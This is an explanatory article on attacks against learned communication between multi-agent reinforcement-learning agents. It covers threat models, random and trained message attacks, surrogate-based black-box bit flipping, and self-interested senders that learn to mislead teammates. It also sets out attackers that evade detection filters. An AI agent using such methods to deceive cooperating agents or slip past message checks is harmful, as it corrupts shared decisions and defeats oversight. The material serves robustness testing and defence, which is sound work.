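# Defending learned communication between reinforcement-learning agents against random, self-interested and trained message attacks

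## Learned messages and the ways they can be corrupted

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. Researchers have applied it to traffic, robot teams, sensor networks and video games. In many of these tasks each agent sees only its own surroundings, so designers give the agents a channel for messages. Each message is a number or a vector that one agent sends another at a time step.

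Engineers used to specify the content of messages between agents by hand. *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus, 2016) gives the example of robot football, where the players are programmed to report their position and their proximity to the ball. The paper's own method, and many since, let agents learn what to communicate through training. The resulting rule for turning observations into messages and using the messages received is a learned communication protocol.

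A learned communication protocol is useful because receivers act on the messages they get, so anyone who can change those messages after training may be able to steer the receivers. Such a change is a message attack if it harms the receivers or benefits the sender.

### A team of three

One of the games used in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (Xue, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) is small enough to serve as an example throughout. Three predators hunt six prey on a seven-by-seven grid, and each predator sees the three-by-three block around it. At each time step, a predator can move in one of four directions, stay where it is or try to catch a prey. A catch succeeds only if at least two nearby predators try at once. The team receives a reward of 10 for each catch and, in the harder version, a penalty of 0.5 for each failed attempt. An episode ends after 60 steps, or earlier if no prey remain.

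A predator's policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action, given what the predator has seen and received so far. The reward is the number that the environment outputs at each step. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, usually discounted so that a reward $t$ steps from the start is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is a little below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 10 for a catch at step 20 adds about 8.2 to the return. Training adjusts the policies to raise the expected return.

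Each predator sees only nine of the board's 49 cells. A predator next to a prey therefore often cannot tell whether a partner is close enough to help, and in the harder version a wrong guess lowers the reward. The agents need messages because of this partial observation. The team scores when the first predator's message leads the second to come over. If an attacker alters that message so that the second predator walks to the far corner, the first tries its catch alone and fails.

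### The decision problem with communication

The usual formal model is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process with communication, Dec-POMDP-Com for short. In the version that Xue and colleagues use, the environment has a state $s$, which no agent sees in full. Agent $i$ draws a partial observation from it and adds this to its history $\tau_i$ of past observations and actions. It then has two policies:

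$$v_i(m_i^{out} \mid \tau_i, m_i^{in}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad p_i(a_i \mid \tau_i, m_i^{in}).$$

The message policy $v_i$ produces the outgoing message, and the action policy $p_i$ picks the action. Both take the incoming message $m_i^{in}$ as input. A function $C(m_i^{in} \mid \mathbf{m}^{out}, i)$ combines the messages that the other agents send into this single input. Xue and colleagues call $C$ the communication protocol, but "aggregation" is clearer because a full protocol also includes how agents write and use messages. The joint action $\mathbf{a}$ moves the environment to its next state, and every agent receives the same reward $R(s, \mathbf{a})$. Together, the policies should maximise $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\right]$.

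Neither $R$ nor the rule for the next state depends on messages, so a false message can lower the return only by changing a receiver's action. Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026), in *Finding the Weakest Link*, therefore distinguish attack success from attack impact. An attack succeeds when the victim, the agent whose incoming messages the attacker corrupts, chooses a different action. Its impact is the effect of that action on the system's performance. An attack can succeed and have little impact, because a well-trained agent often has a second action nearly as good as the first. For example, a predator may go around its prey to the left instead of the right and lose nothing. The meaning of a claim about an attack or a defence therefore depends on which of the two was measured.

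Most methods train the agents centrally, so the algorithm can use every agent's observations and actions during training. In deployment, each agent acts using only its own observations and the messages it receives.

### How receivers combine messages

Zhu, Dastani and Wang (2022), in *A Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication*, sort methods by how they combine several messages. Some concatenate the messages into one input. This preserves all the information, but the input grows with every sender, and researchers have tried it with only a few agents. Others weight all messages equally. The largest group weights them unequally, using attention or a network that learns how to combine them.

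CommNet, the method of Sukhbaatar and colleagues, takes the plain average. Each of $J$ agents encodes its view of the environment as a vector, its hidden state $h_j$. In each round of communication, indexed by $i$, agent $j$ receives the mean of the others' hidden states and uses it to update its own:

$$c_j^{i} = \frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{j' \neq j} h_{j'}^{i}, \qquad h_j^{i+1} = f^i(h_j^{i}, c_j^{i}).$$

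There can be several such rounds within a time step before any agent acts, and $c_j$ is normally zero in the first. CommNet was tested on a traffic junction, a grid of 14 by 14 cells with at most ten cars, each of which can accelerate or brake. A collision brings a penalty of 10, and every car on the grid adds a penalty of 0.01 times the number of steps since it arrived, which discourages jams. With the simplest network tested, cars without communication collided in 20.6% of episodes and CommNet cars in 2.2%. The gain from communication grew as the cars' vision was narrowed. With no vision, CommNet cars still avoided collisions in 90% of episodes.

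That last figure is impressive, but it should also worry a defender, because cars that drive blind rely on their messages. If an attacker adds $\delta$ to a single message, the mean moves by $\delta/(J-1)$, which is half of $\delta$ in the team of three predators and a ninth of it among ten cars. The error shrinks as the team grows, but nothing in the formula limits $\delta$, so an attacker who can send any vector can move the mean as far as it likes. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, describe an agent that steers by the average of the GPS coordinates it receives. An attacker can pull that average away by sending one extreme pair of coordinates.

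Checking the messages for corruption by reading them is difficult because training determines what the vectors mean. When Sukhbaatar and colleagues projected the traffic messages onto two dimensions, they found most of them close to zero, with a few distinct clusters, and had to work out afterwards how the clusters related to the cars' situations.

TarMAC replaces the equal shares with attention weights. Das, Gervet and colleagues (2018), in *TarMAC*, split each message into two parts: a signature $k_i$, which encodes properties of the agents that the message is meant for, and a value $v_i$, which carries the content. The receiver $j$ computes a query vector $q_j$ from its own hidden state. The dot product of query and signature scores the match, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1:

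$$\alpha_{ji} = \frac{\exp\left(q_j^{\top} k_i/\sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{l=1}^{N} \exp\left(q_j^{\top} k_l/\sqrt{d_k}\right)}, \qquad c_j = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_{ji} v_i,$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the signature. In one of the authors' examples, four agents search an image for patches of a given colour. When one of them passes over blue, the agent that has to find blue starts to give its messages a high weight, and later arrives at the right place. Nobody told the agents to do this. The weights came out of training on the task reward alone.

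Attention lets a receiver give a useless message almost no weight, but a corrupted sender can raise its own message's weight because the sender supplies half of the score. The weights measure relevance and were not designed to measure honesty. Suppose each of the three predators weighs its own message along with the two others, and all three scores are equal, so that each message has a weight of one third. If a corrupted sender finds a signature that raises its score by 3, its message's weight rises to $e^3/(e^3+2)$, or about 0.91, and the two honest messages share the rest. This is arithmetic on the formula, not an experimental result, and the attacker would have to know or learn what the receiver's queries look like.

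Graph neural networks generalise both schemes. Each agent is a node, and an edge joins two agents that can communicate. The survey *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes three operations that such a network repeats: it computes messages, propagates them along the edges and aggregates them at each node. Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation*, write one layer as

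$$g_i = \sigma\Big(h_0(f_i) + \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i} \alpha_{ij}\, h_1(f_j)\Big).$$

Here $f_i$ are agent $i$'s initial features, $h_0$ and $h_1$ are learned linear maps, $\mathcal{N}_i$ is the set of agents within range, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight of neighbour $j$. Equal weights give something close to CommNet, which also has a version that averages only over agents within range. Weights computed from the features give something close to TarMAC.

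When agents communicate over a graph, the reach of a false message depends on how many hops the data can travel. *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020) uses a layer that collects data over several hops, $\mathbf{X}' = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \mathbf{S}^k \mathbf{X} \mathbf{H}_k$. The rows of $\mathbf{X}$ are the agents' messages, the matrix $\mathbf{S}$ records which agents are connected, and $\mathbf{H}_k$ holds the learned weights for data from $k$ hops away. A false message can therefore influence agents up to $K$ hops from its sender. Mitchell and colleagues allow one exchange per step and no forwarding, so the damage within a step is limited to the sender's neighbourhood.

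Readers cannot tell from the label "graph-based" which of these designs a system uses. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Network-Based Communication* (Cuzin-Rambaud, Matignon and Morge, 2026) found the approaches in this family poorly distinguished and proposed one general process to describe them.

Later work attacks a fourth method, NDQ. In *Learning Nearly Decomposable Value Functions Via Communication Minimization*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) train NDQ agents to send short messages, and only when the messages help the receiver choose an action. This cut communication by more than 80% in StarCraft II combat tasks without a loss in performance.

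### Why training leaves receivers trusting

In CommNet, TarMAC and most graph-based methods, messages are continuous, so the training algorithm can differentiate through them. When receiver $j$ makes a bad decision, the error signal passes back through $j$'s network, the aggregation step and the network of sender $i$. It shifts $i$'s messages in the direction that would have helped $j$, and adjusts $j$'s parameters to make better use of those messages. When messages are discrete, the sender learns from reward instead. In both cases, the sender and receiver are trained towards the same goal.

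During training, every message comes from a teammate trained to raise the same return, and often from a copy of the receiver's own network, since many methods share one set of parameters across the team. Because there are no false messages in training, trusting messages earns the highest return. If a receiver began to discount its messages as a precaution, it would lose useful information, the return would fall, and the next updates would undo the change.

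In an early paper, Sukhbaatar and colleagues call full cooperation a simplifying assumption and point out that it removes any difference between separate controllers and one large controller for all the agents. Mitchell and colleagues made the same observation about the graph-based methods that existed in 2020. In practice, according to Sun and colleagues, developers train the team somewhere safe, such as a simulator, then deploy it where other people can reach the channel.

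Some training conditions give agents partial protection against corrupted messages. Some methods add random noise to the channel during training, which teaches receivers to tolerate small errors, but the noise is not chosen to cause the most harm. Training agents with conflicting interests has a stronger effect. Zhu and colleagues report that in experiments with a method called IC3Net, opponents learned to avoid exploitation by no longer communicating. This also gives up the benefit of communication, which a cooperative team can hardly do without.

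An easy first check is to remove, delay, corrupt and restrict a communication module's messages and measure how performance changes, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends. The drop in performance after removal shows how much the team relies on the channel, but it doesn't measure the worst case, because a false message can do more harm than a missing one.

### What defines a threat

"Robust to message attacks" means very little unless we know which attacks. The choices below vary from paper to paper, often without much discussion, and defences that rest on different choices are not comparable.

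An attacker first needs access to the channel. It may intercept messages in transit, take over an agent and alter what it sends, or insert new messages. Standen and colleagues treat changing existing messages and injecting new ones as separate problems. Sun and colleagues note that encryption protects the link but does not stop a hacked agent from sending false messages, which it encrypts like any others. They also count broken sensors and failed transmissions as corruption, arguing that an accident is no worse than an attack.

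Attacks differ in how many messages the attacker can change at one step. In a team of $N$ agents, a receiver gets up to $N-1$ messages, and one corrupted message out of two is a different problem from one out of nineteen. Some defences, including one that Sun and colleagues offer with a proof, work only when the number of corrupted messages is below a limit. If several senders are corrupted, it also matters whether they coordinate. Xue and colleagues assume that they do not, because coordination would make them easier to notice, whereas Sun and colleagues allow for attackers that collaborate.

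The size of the change divides the literature more than anything else. One tradition, which comes from work on image classifiers, permits only small changes: the altered message must lie within a fixed distance of the original, usually in a standard norm. Standen and colleagues use the Euclidean distance. Xue and colleagues let the attacker add a learned vector $\delta$ to the original message, or blend the two,

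$$m^{adv} = (1-\omega)\, m^{out} + \omega\, \delta,$$

so that $\omega = 1$ replaces the message outright, and they penalise the attacker during training for straying far from the original. The other tradition permits any replacement. Sun and colleagues argue for this on the ground that distance is a poor guide to what people notice. If an attacker swaps one word in a sentence or shifts a signal by a few bits, the numerical change is large and the result still looks ordinary. They are right about messages with a readable form. For learned vectors it is less clear what "looks ordinary" means, and a filter that has seen many normal messages might well catch a large jump. What does follow is that a result for small changes tells a defender nothing about replacement.

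Researchers have given less attention to the timing of attacks. An attacker who attacks at every step is easier to detect than one who waits until two predators are about to close in. Standen and colleagues wrote in 2026 that they knew of no published work on when to attack a team of learning agents rather than a single agent. They also found that earlier message attacks had either chosen messages without regard to effect or targeted teams so small that there was only one message to corrupt. Their attack uses gradients to choose the victim, the messages and the moment. These choices, together with new objectives for the attack, made it more effective in half of the thirty scenarios they tried. Tests published before 2026 may therefore understate what a well-informed attacker can do with few messages, though by how much depends heavily on the task.

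An attacker that aims to harm the team minimises its expected return, $\min \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$, while a self-interested agent maximises its own reward and ignores that of the others. Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a self-interested sender inside a cooperative team, and they stress that such an agent need not be designed to be hostile, because misleading the others can earn it more reward when rewards come from a limited pool. It may also tell the truth whenever doing so increases its reward, so a defender cannot expect its messages always to be false.

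An attacker can deliver the same false message to every receiver (a broadcast attack) or change only what one agent receives (a single-victim attack). Sun and colleagues define their threat in terms of one victim, as do Standen and colleagues.

Finally, attackers differ in what they know about their target. Security research usually distinguishes white-box attackers, which know the target's parameters, from black-box attackers, which do not. Xue and colleagues chose the black-box case as more realistic, while Standen and colleagues chose the white-box case to examine the worst case. A black-box attacker can still be strong, because it can become a trained attacker, a policy that learns by trial and error which false messages lower the return most.

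A finer scale is more useful for judging defences. Mitchell and colleagues sort non-cooperative senders into four levels, based on what the senders know about the team and about any check on their messages.

| Level | What the sender knows | How it sends |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty | Nothing that it uses | Its messages serve no goal; it may just be broken |
| Naive | How teammates encode messages and act, and how they combine normal messages | It may manipulate, but makes no attempt to avoid detection |
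| Cautious | The same, and that some detection mechanism may exist, though not how it works | It keeps its messages within the range of a cooperative agent's |
| Omniscient | The team's communication and the detection mechanism, perfectly | It optimises directly against both |

A naive sender already counts as white-box with respect to the team, but it does not know the defence. A claimed protection is most likely to fail when the sender is omniscient rather than naive. An adaptive attacker, which is trained or retrained against the defence in place, is close to an omniscient sender. It does not need to know the defence perfectly, only to have enough chances to try attacks against it. Mitchell and colleagues accept that a filter may do less well against omniscient senders. They ask that it work as well as possible against naive and cautious senders without making the team much more vulnerable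 to omniscient ones. This aim is reasonable where the details of a defence can stay secret, but weak where attackers can buy a copy of the robot.

### Messages, observations and actions

Much of the research on attacks against reinforcement learning concerns a single agent and does not involve messages. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) divides attacks on a running agent into four classes, according to whether the attacker manipulates the environment's state, the agent's observations, its actions or its rewards.

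Formally, a message attack is a kind of observation attack, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, because the policy takes observations and messages as one input and the attacker controls part of it. The difference still matters a great deal to a defender. If an attacker controls an agent's own sensors, the agent has nothing reliable to check them against. Under a message attack, the agent's own observations and the messages the attacker did not touch stay intact. A predator that receives a vector usually sent when prey is near, but sees only empty cells where the prey should be, has some evidence that the message is false.

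Attacks through actions are easier to notice than attacks through messages. An attacker can mislead a victim by making another agent behave strangely in front of it, but that agent then earns less reward and looks odd. In the threat model of Xue and colleagues, a malicious agent changes only its messages and keeps its old action policy, so it acts as before. They exclude implicit communication, where agents inform each other through their visible actions, because an attack there would require bizarre behaviour that would be easy to notice.

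An attacker can also disturb messages without tampering with the link. *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* (2025) describes VSA, a 2023 attack in which a malicious agent takes poor actions that disturb the messages its victims receive. A defence that looks for tampering on the link would not detect this attack.

### The gap as it looked in 2022

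Xue and colleagues found that the work closest to their own dealt either with random attacks in particular competitive games or with defences for particular communication methods. Cooperative teams, which depend on communication most, had no general defence, meaning one that works across communication methods and attacks, including attacks it was not trained on.

Xue and colleagues' description does not fit very well with either of the two papers they had in mind, one by Blumenkamp and Prorok and the other by Mitchell and colleagues. They write that Blumenkamp and Prorok introduced random noise into communication, but Blumenkamp and Prorok report a sender trained by policy gradient to raise its own reward. They write that Mitchell and colleagues defend against random attacks, but Mitchell and colleagues designed their filter, which weighs each message by how well it agrees with the others,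 with all four levels of sender in mind. The judgement about generality looks safer, because the filter belongs to one family of communication methods, graph networks that sum their messages, and relies on nearby agents seeing related things.

The 2025 paper on decentralisation-oriented training also criticises earlier defences, which it says often add a processing step for abnormal messages but leave the team's communication policy unchanged. The following sections examine whether Xue and colleagues' 2022 judgement was fair at the time, and whether any defence since then, including their own, can be called "general".

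## Testing a team with random messages and with a trained attacker

Measuring how much false messages hurt the team is useful before adding a defence. The tester freezes the trained policies and makes four runs. The first uses honest messages and enough episodes to get a stable average return, which is the clean performance. The second has no messages and shows what the team earns when its agents have only their own observations. The last two use false messages, with the false values picked at random in one (a random attack) and by a trained attacker in the other.

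The run without messages helps explain the other results. If random messages reduce the team's performance no more than silence does, the loss of information is enough to explain the drop. If they reduce it more, the agents are acting on false content.

### Noise or replacement

The term "random attack" refers to two different tests. One adds noise to the true message, $m' = m + \eta$, with $\eta$ drawn from a normal distribution with a small spread. Most of the content survives, so this test only checks whether the receiver's decisions are steady near its usual inputs. The other test discards the true message entirely and draws a new one at random from all the messages the channel allows.

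*Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes normally distributed noise as a baseline for corrupted observations and calls it relatively easy to mitigate. It separates this baseline from greedy attacks, which exploit a policy's weakness at a single time step, and from learned attacks, which aim at the long-term result. *SAJA* (2025), which attacks observations and actions, uses a harsher kind of noise that moves each coordinate up or down at random by the full amount $\epsilon$ that the attack limit permits. Random attacks on messages can also use the full limit, so that if a trained attacker does more damage, larger changes can't be the only reason.

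When an attack replaces messages, the tester has to decide what counts as a valid message. Sun and colleagues use a game in which nine agents look for food of their own colour and tell one another where it is. Each coordinate of a message lies between −1 and 1, and their random attacker sets every coordinate to either −1 or 1. In an image-classification task with learned messages, they keep each false coordinate between −3 and 3.

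A learned protocol has no specified range of valid values, so the tester has to measure the range from messages recorded in clean runs. Learned messages tend to form clusters, so a random vector within that range may still be unlike any message the team sends. Replaying a real message from another moment avoids this problem because the message has a normal form but the wrong content. Sun and colleagues do something similar in a stock-keeping task where each message lists the demand for three products. One of their attacks shuffles the sender's true figures among the products.

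### Two findings that seem to conflict

Xue and colleagues saw no obvious fall in CommNet's return when their attack began, and concluded that random noise in a message hardly disrupts coordination. Sun and colleagues call random messages drawn from the valid range "already a strong attack". Both statements are fair because they concern different attacks on different receivers.

The observation about CommNet comes from the first stage of training an attacker, when its network is still untrained. Such a network usually outputs values near zero, so the false messages were probably close to noise. Only one of the three predators sent them, and CommNet averages the messages it receives, which dilutes the false ones. In the food game, by contrast, the false message is at the edge of the valid range, and the receiver's network takes each message as a separate input instead of averaging them. The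 message also directly indicates where the victim should go.

Results from the image task support the averaging explanation. Each of the task's nine agents averages the eight messages it receives. Sun and colleagues found that the undefended team was moderately robust when a few of those messages were random, but performed much worse when six were.

### An illustrative calculation

In an invented example, a victim steers by the average of eight reported coordinates, and the true value is 0. Seven senders report 0, and an attacker replaces the eighth message. The same arithmetic holds for any average of eight.

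A number drawn uniformly from −100 to 100 has a standard deviation of $100/\sqrt{3} \approx 57.7$. Dividing by eight gives a typical error of about 7.2 in the average. An attacker that always sends 100 shifts the average by 12.5, less than twice as much, so by this measure the random attack looks almost as effective as the deliberate one.

Now suppose errors add up, as they do when the victim drifts further off course at each step. Independent random errors partly cancel, so their total grows with the square root of the number of steps. After 100 steps, their typical total is about 72, while the constant message, which pushes the victim in the same direction every time, produces a total of 1,250.

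| False message | Error in the average at one step | Total after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| True value plus noise with standard deviation 1 | 0.125 | 1.25 |
| Random value from −100 to 100 | 7.2 | 72 |
| Either −100 or 100, at random | 12.5 | 125 |
| Always 100 | 12.5 | 1,250 |

*Errors for the three random messages are standard deviations.*

The most useful comparison is between the last two rows, where both attacks cause an error of the same size at each step. After 100 steps, the constant attack has done ten times the damage, only because it keeps its direction. A random attack on an average is weak because it is not directed toward a goal, and making its messages more extreme only partly makes up for that.

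The assumption that errors add up favours the deliberate attacker. If the victim checks its own sensors and corrects its course at every step, errors never build up. And if a single wrong move ends the episode, as a crash would, a random message may do nearly as much harm as one the attacker chose.

### When random messages do most of the damage

Some teams do collapse under random messages. *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* tested T2MAC and I2C, two methods in which agents learn whom to communicate with. One attack generated random messages within the valid range, and the other used reinforcement learning to find the messages that lower the victim's reward most. The table shows the share of episodes in which the undefended team completed its task.

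| Method and task | Clean | Random messages | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2MAC, StarCraft | 81.2% | 32.1% | 27.8% |
| T2MAC, navigation | 87.4% | 37.7% | 30.1% |
| T2MAC, traffic junction | 91.7% | 43.6% | 45.8% |
| T2MAC, predator and prey | 88.6% | 39.1% | 37.9% |
| I2C, StarCraft | 76.9% | 27.4% | 22.4% |
| I2C, navigation | 80.1% | 30.8% | 24.3% |
| I2C, traffic junction | 85.2% | 38.2% | 37.7% |
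| I2C, predator and prey | 82.4% | 35.7% | 32.5% |

In every row, random messages cause at least 86% of the fall that the trained attacker causes. The paper also found that 30% of T2MAC's channels carried nearly 70% of its communication. These teams may depend so heavily on a few links that random messages on those links are enough to break them, so a trained attacker can do little more damage.

A team that fails a random test is at risk from broken sensors and clumsy intruders, and testers do not need to train an attacker to show this. A team that passes has shown only that it tolerates random corruption of the tested size in the tested number of messages. This is useful to know when hardware might break, but the team could still fail against an attacker that picks a harmful direction and keeps altering messages in that direction.

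### How Xue and colleagues train an attacker

In their 2022 experiments, Xue and colleagues first train the team, then pick one agent at random to be malicious and give it a third policy, $\xi$, alongside its action policy and message policy. This policy takes as input the agent's history $\tau$, the incoming message $m^{in}$ and the honest message $m^{out}$ the agent was about to send. A small network uses these inputs to compute the mean of a normal distribution with a fixed spread. The attacker draws a vector $\delta$ from that distribution and either adds it to the honest message or blends the two to produce $m^{adv}$.

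The random draw makes the attacker explore. When a draw happens to hurt the team, training makes similar draws more likely in similar situations. The training method is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. The attacker maximises

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big)\right] - \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\left[(m^{out} - m^{adv})^2\right],$$

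where $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the network.

The advantage $A$ measures how much better than expected a false message turned out for the attacker. Its reward is the team's reward with the sign reversed. With $e$ for the attacker's three inputs and $e'$ for the same inputs one step later,

$$A = -r + V(e') - V(e),$$

where $r$ is the team's reward at this step and $V$ is a second learned function that estimates the negative of the return the team has still to earn. Suppose the attacker expects the team to earn another 30, so that $V(e) = -30$. It sends a false message, the team earns nothing at this step, and the estimate for the rest is now $V(e') = -24$. The advantage is $0 - 24 + 30 = 6$, so the team is 6 worse off than the attacker expected.

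The ratio $\rho$ is how likely the new policy is to draw this $\delta$, divided by how likely the previous policy was. Multiplying it by $A$ rewards the attacker for making harmful draws more probable. The clip limits how much a single update can gain from changing these probabilities. Xue and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.5, so once a harmful draw is 1.5 times as likely as before, making it more likely still does not increase the objective in that update.

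The last term penalises the distance between the false message and the honest one, which should make the attack harder to notice. Its weight $\alpha$ is 0.001, so a squared distance of 100 lowers the objective by only 0.1, while a catch that the team misses is worth 10. This penalty is so small that the attacker is closer to one that may replace messages freely than to one that may make only small changes. In an example that Xue and colleagues give from the NDQ method, the attacked messages do look quite different from the originals.

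### What the attacker did to the predators

The CommNet experiment uses the game of three predators and six prey, with one malicious predator. Xue and colleagues ran it with and without the penalty for failed catches, using five random seeds for each version. As the attacker trained, the team's return fell by 40% without the penalty and by 33% with it.

Xue and colleagues stopped training the attacker when the team's return fell to thresholds they had set in advance, 23 without the penalty and 20 with it. They needed a fixed attacker to train their defence, a message filter. The percentages therefore mostly reflect where they stopped, and longer training might have lowered the return further. A 40% fall to 23 implies a return of about 38 without an attack, so the malicious predator reduced the team's return by about 15. If the return is undiscounted, that is the reward for one and a half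 catches.

The same method gave weaker results against TarMAC, whose receivers use attention weights. On a small traffic junction with at most five cars, the success rate fell from 99.9% to 87.2%. On a large one with up to twenty cars, it fell from 94.9% to 88.75%, with a margin of 7.29 points either way, so that fall could be due to chance. One lying car among twenty may have less influence, but the result is too imprecise to show whether it does. In two StarCraft tasks with three NDQ agents each, a single malicious agent sharply lowered the win rate. When Xue and colleagues added a fourth agent and made two of the four malicious, the attackers learned to do harm in fewer training steps.

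### Running the trained test

A tester can follow the same procedure with a few changes. The trained attacker should corrupt the same number of messages as the random one, within the same limits, since otherwise a difference in the team's return may not reflect the attacker's skill. The tester should train the attacker until the team's return stops falling, repeat the training from several random starts, and report the lowest return, because a defender needs to know how much damage the best attacker did. An average over starts is more suitable for measuring a learning method.

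The random test also checks the trained one. An attacker that can send any valid message could always send random ones, so if it does less harm than random messages do, it has not learned the best attack available. The T2MAC row for the traffic junction may be an example, as the team completed 45.8% of episodes under the trained attacker and 43.6% under random messages. The gap is small and could be noise, but a tester who saw it should still train the attacker further before reporting 45.8% as the team's worst case.

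If the tester knows the team's parameters, a gradient attack takes less computation than training a policy. It finds the small change to a message that would shift the victim's decision most, and applies it. In 2026 Standen and colleagues tested such attacks, allowing a distance of at most 1 between the true and the false message. Their results suggest three precautions.

A test should measure the team's reward as well as the agents' actions. At a large traffic junction where cars shared their raw observations, one attack changed the victim's action every time it struck, which was at about half of all steps, but the team's reward fell only from −28.2 to −29.4. Another attack on about the same share of steps brought the reward down to −218.4. Timing probably explains much of the difference, since a car at this junction can only stop or go, which leaves an attack only one other action to cause.

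An attack can also help the team. In a navigation task with shared observations, Standen and colleagues attacked about a quarter of the steps, and the reward rose from 1.56 to around 2 under several of the attacks. They attribute such gains to local optima, meaning that training had left the team with good but not optimal behavior, and the attacks sometimes led it to act better. A gain under attack is therefore a sign that the team needs more training, and not evidence that it is robust.

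The third precaution concerns discrete messages. The same attacks had little effect on RIAL, a method in which agents learn to pick each message from a small fixed set. At the large junction, the lowest reward under any attack was −32.8, against −25.8 without one, while the team with shared observations fell as low as −261.1. But the RIAL messages were pairs of numbers, each either 1 or −1, so two different messages were at least 2 apart, and a change of length 1 could not turn one valid message into another. The experiment shows that RIAL agents tolerate distorted messages, but it did not test an attacker that swaps one valid message for another, which is more likely on a real digital link.

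### An attacker that can only watch and listen

Xue and colleagues' attacker doesn't need the team's parameters, but it does need to play against the team many times and see the team's reward. The team's owner might notice these practice runs. *Hijacking Robot Teams Through Adversarial Communication* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker with no access to the team's parameters, rewards or environment. It works only from recordings of what the agents observed, sent and did.

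The attacker first trains a surrogate for each agent, a network that imitates the agent's choices in the recordings. It then needs something to aim for, since it cannot see the reward. Wu and colleagues assume that the team usually acts well, so unusual actions are probably bad ones. The attacker's reward is

$$R^{adv} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} \log \pi_j^{surr}(a_j \mid \upsilon_j, m_j),$$

where $\upsilon_j$ is what agent $j$ observes, $m_j$ the messages it receives and $a_j$ its action. If the surrogates give an action a probability of 0.9, it adds about 0.1 to the sum. An action with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. From this reward the attacker learns a function that estimates the long-term value of each combination of actions, and then trains its message policy to steer the surrogates towards combinations with a high value. All of this happens offline.

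Messages in these experiments consist of 16 bits. The attacker outputs a value $\delta$ for each bit, and the false message is

$$M^{adv} = \delta\,(1 - M^{out}) + (1-\delta)\,M^{out},$$

so $\delta = 1$ flips the bit and $\delta = 0$ leaves it alone. A penalty on the number of flips keeps the attack small. Wu and colleagues also tried letting the attacker write the new message directly. In a game with blind pursuers, that version changed 38.7% of the bits and the flipping version only 7.5%, and the flipping version did more harm for each bit it changed.

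Wu and colleagues compare the trained attacker with random flipping of the same number of bits, which is a good control. In all three simulated games, the trained attacker lowered the reward more than random flipping did, whatever the number of flips, though the gap narrowed with fewer flips. In one game, predators see the prey only when it is close and rely on messages the rest of the time. Random flipping had almost no effect in this game, however many bits it changed. Wu and colleagues explain that the predators also use their own observations, so irregular errors don't confuse them much. The trained attacker, however, made the predators ignore prey they could see.

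A team like this would pass a random test but fail badly against an attacker who had only recorded it. The game with blind pursuers helps explain why random attacks do so poorly. Each pursuer receives 48 bits per step from three observers, and 7.5% of 48 is between three and four bits. Four bits can be chosen out of 48 in 194,580 ways. Over 50 episodes of 100 steps, a tester who flips four random bits per step has about a 1 in 40 chance of hitting one particular combination at least once. Many combinations may do harm, so the odds of hitting a harmful one are better than that, but the attacker has to find harmful flips at step after step.

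Wu and colleagues then ran the attack on small wheeled robots in the Robotarium, a laboratory that researchers can use remotely. The team's reward depends on its distance from the target, and a higher reward is better.

| Game | Reward, trained attacker | Reward, random flips | Contacts with target, trained attacker | Contacts with target, random flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind pursuers | −0.71 | −0.18 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
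| Speaker guides listener | −0.43 | −0.21 | 0.00 | 0.34 |

For the predators with limited sight, the average Wu and colleagues report under the trained attacker exactly matches the figures for the blind pursuers, which looks like a copying error. The results for the four individual robots average about −0.78, compared with roughly zero under random flips, so the attack worked on these predators too. The averages come from only three episodes per setting, and the comparison omits the robots' performance without an attack. The paper's main claim, that the attack lowered the reward by 201% more than random flipping, means little when some rewards are this close to zero. Still, the direction of the result is consistent, and the attack carried over from surrogates to real robots.

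This attacker is called "black-box" but still needs enough recordings of every agent's observations, messages and actions to train good imitations of the agents. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that attacks using such imitations need at least pairs of observations and actions, and that attackers who know less typically do less harm. Keeping the agents' observations private therefore makes this particular attack harder, even if their messages leak.

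Wu and colleagues tested no defence, but they suggest adding a parity bit, which records whether the number of ones in a message is odd or even. This would catch an attacker that flips an odd number of bits and doesn't know about the check. It would miss an attacker that flips two bits, or a hacked sender that computes the parity bit after changing the message.

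## Testing a team when one sender competes for reward

The trained attackers in the previous section gain when the team loses, but a sender can also harm the team without aiming to. For example, if two delivery companies let their robots exchange messages in a shared warehouse, one company might train a robot to maximise only its own deliveries. Blumenkamp and Prorok tested this case in 2020 by putting one self-interested agent into a trained cooperative team and letting it learn what to send.

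The test only makes sense when agents have separate rewards. The three predators all receive the same reward, so a predator that maximised its own return would also maximise the team's and would gain nothing by sending false messages. Blumenkamp and Prorok instead give each agent its own reward, and their cooperative team maximises the sum of these rewards.

### How the self-interested agent learns

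Blumenkamp and Prorok first train the whole team together. Each agent encodes its observation as a vector and sends it to the agents in range. A graph layer combines the vectors, and a final network turns the result into a probability for each action. All agents share one set of parameters, $\theta^c$.

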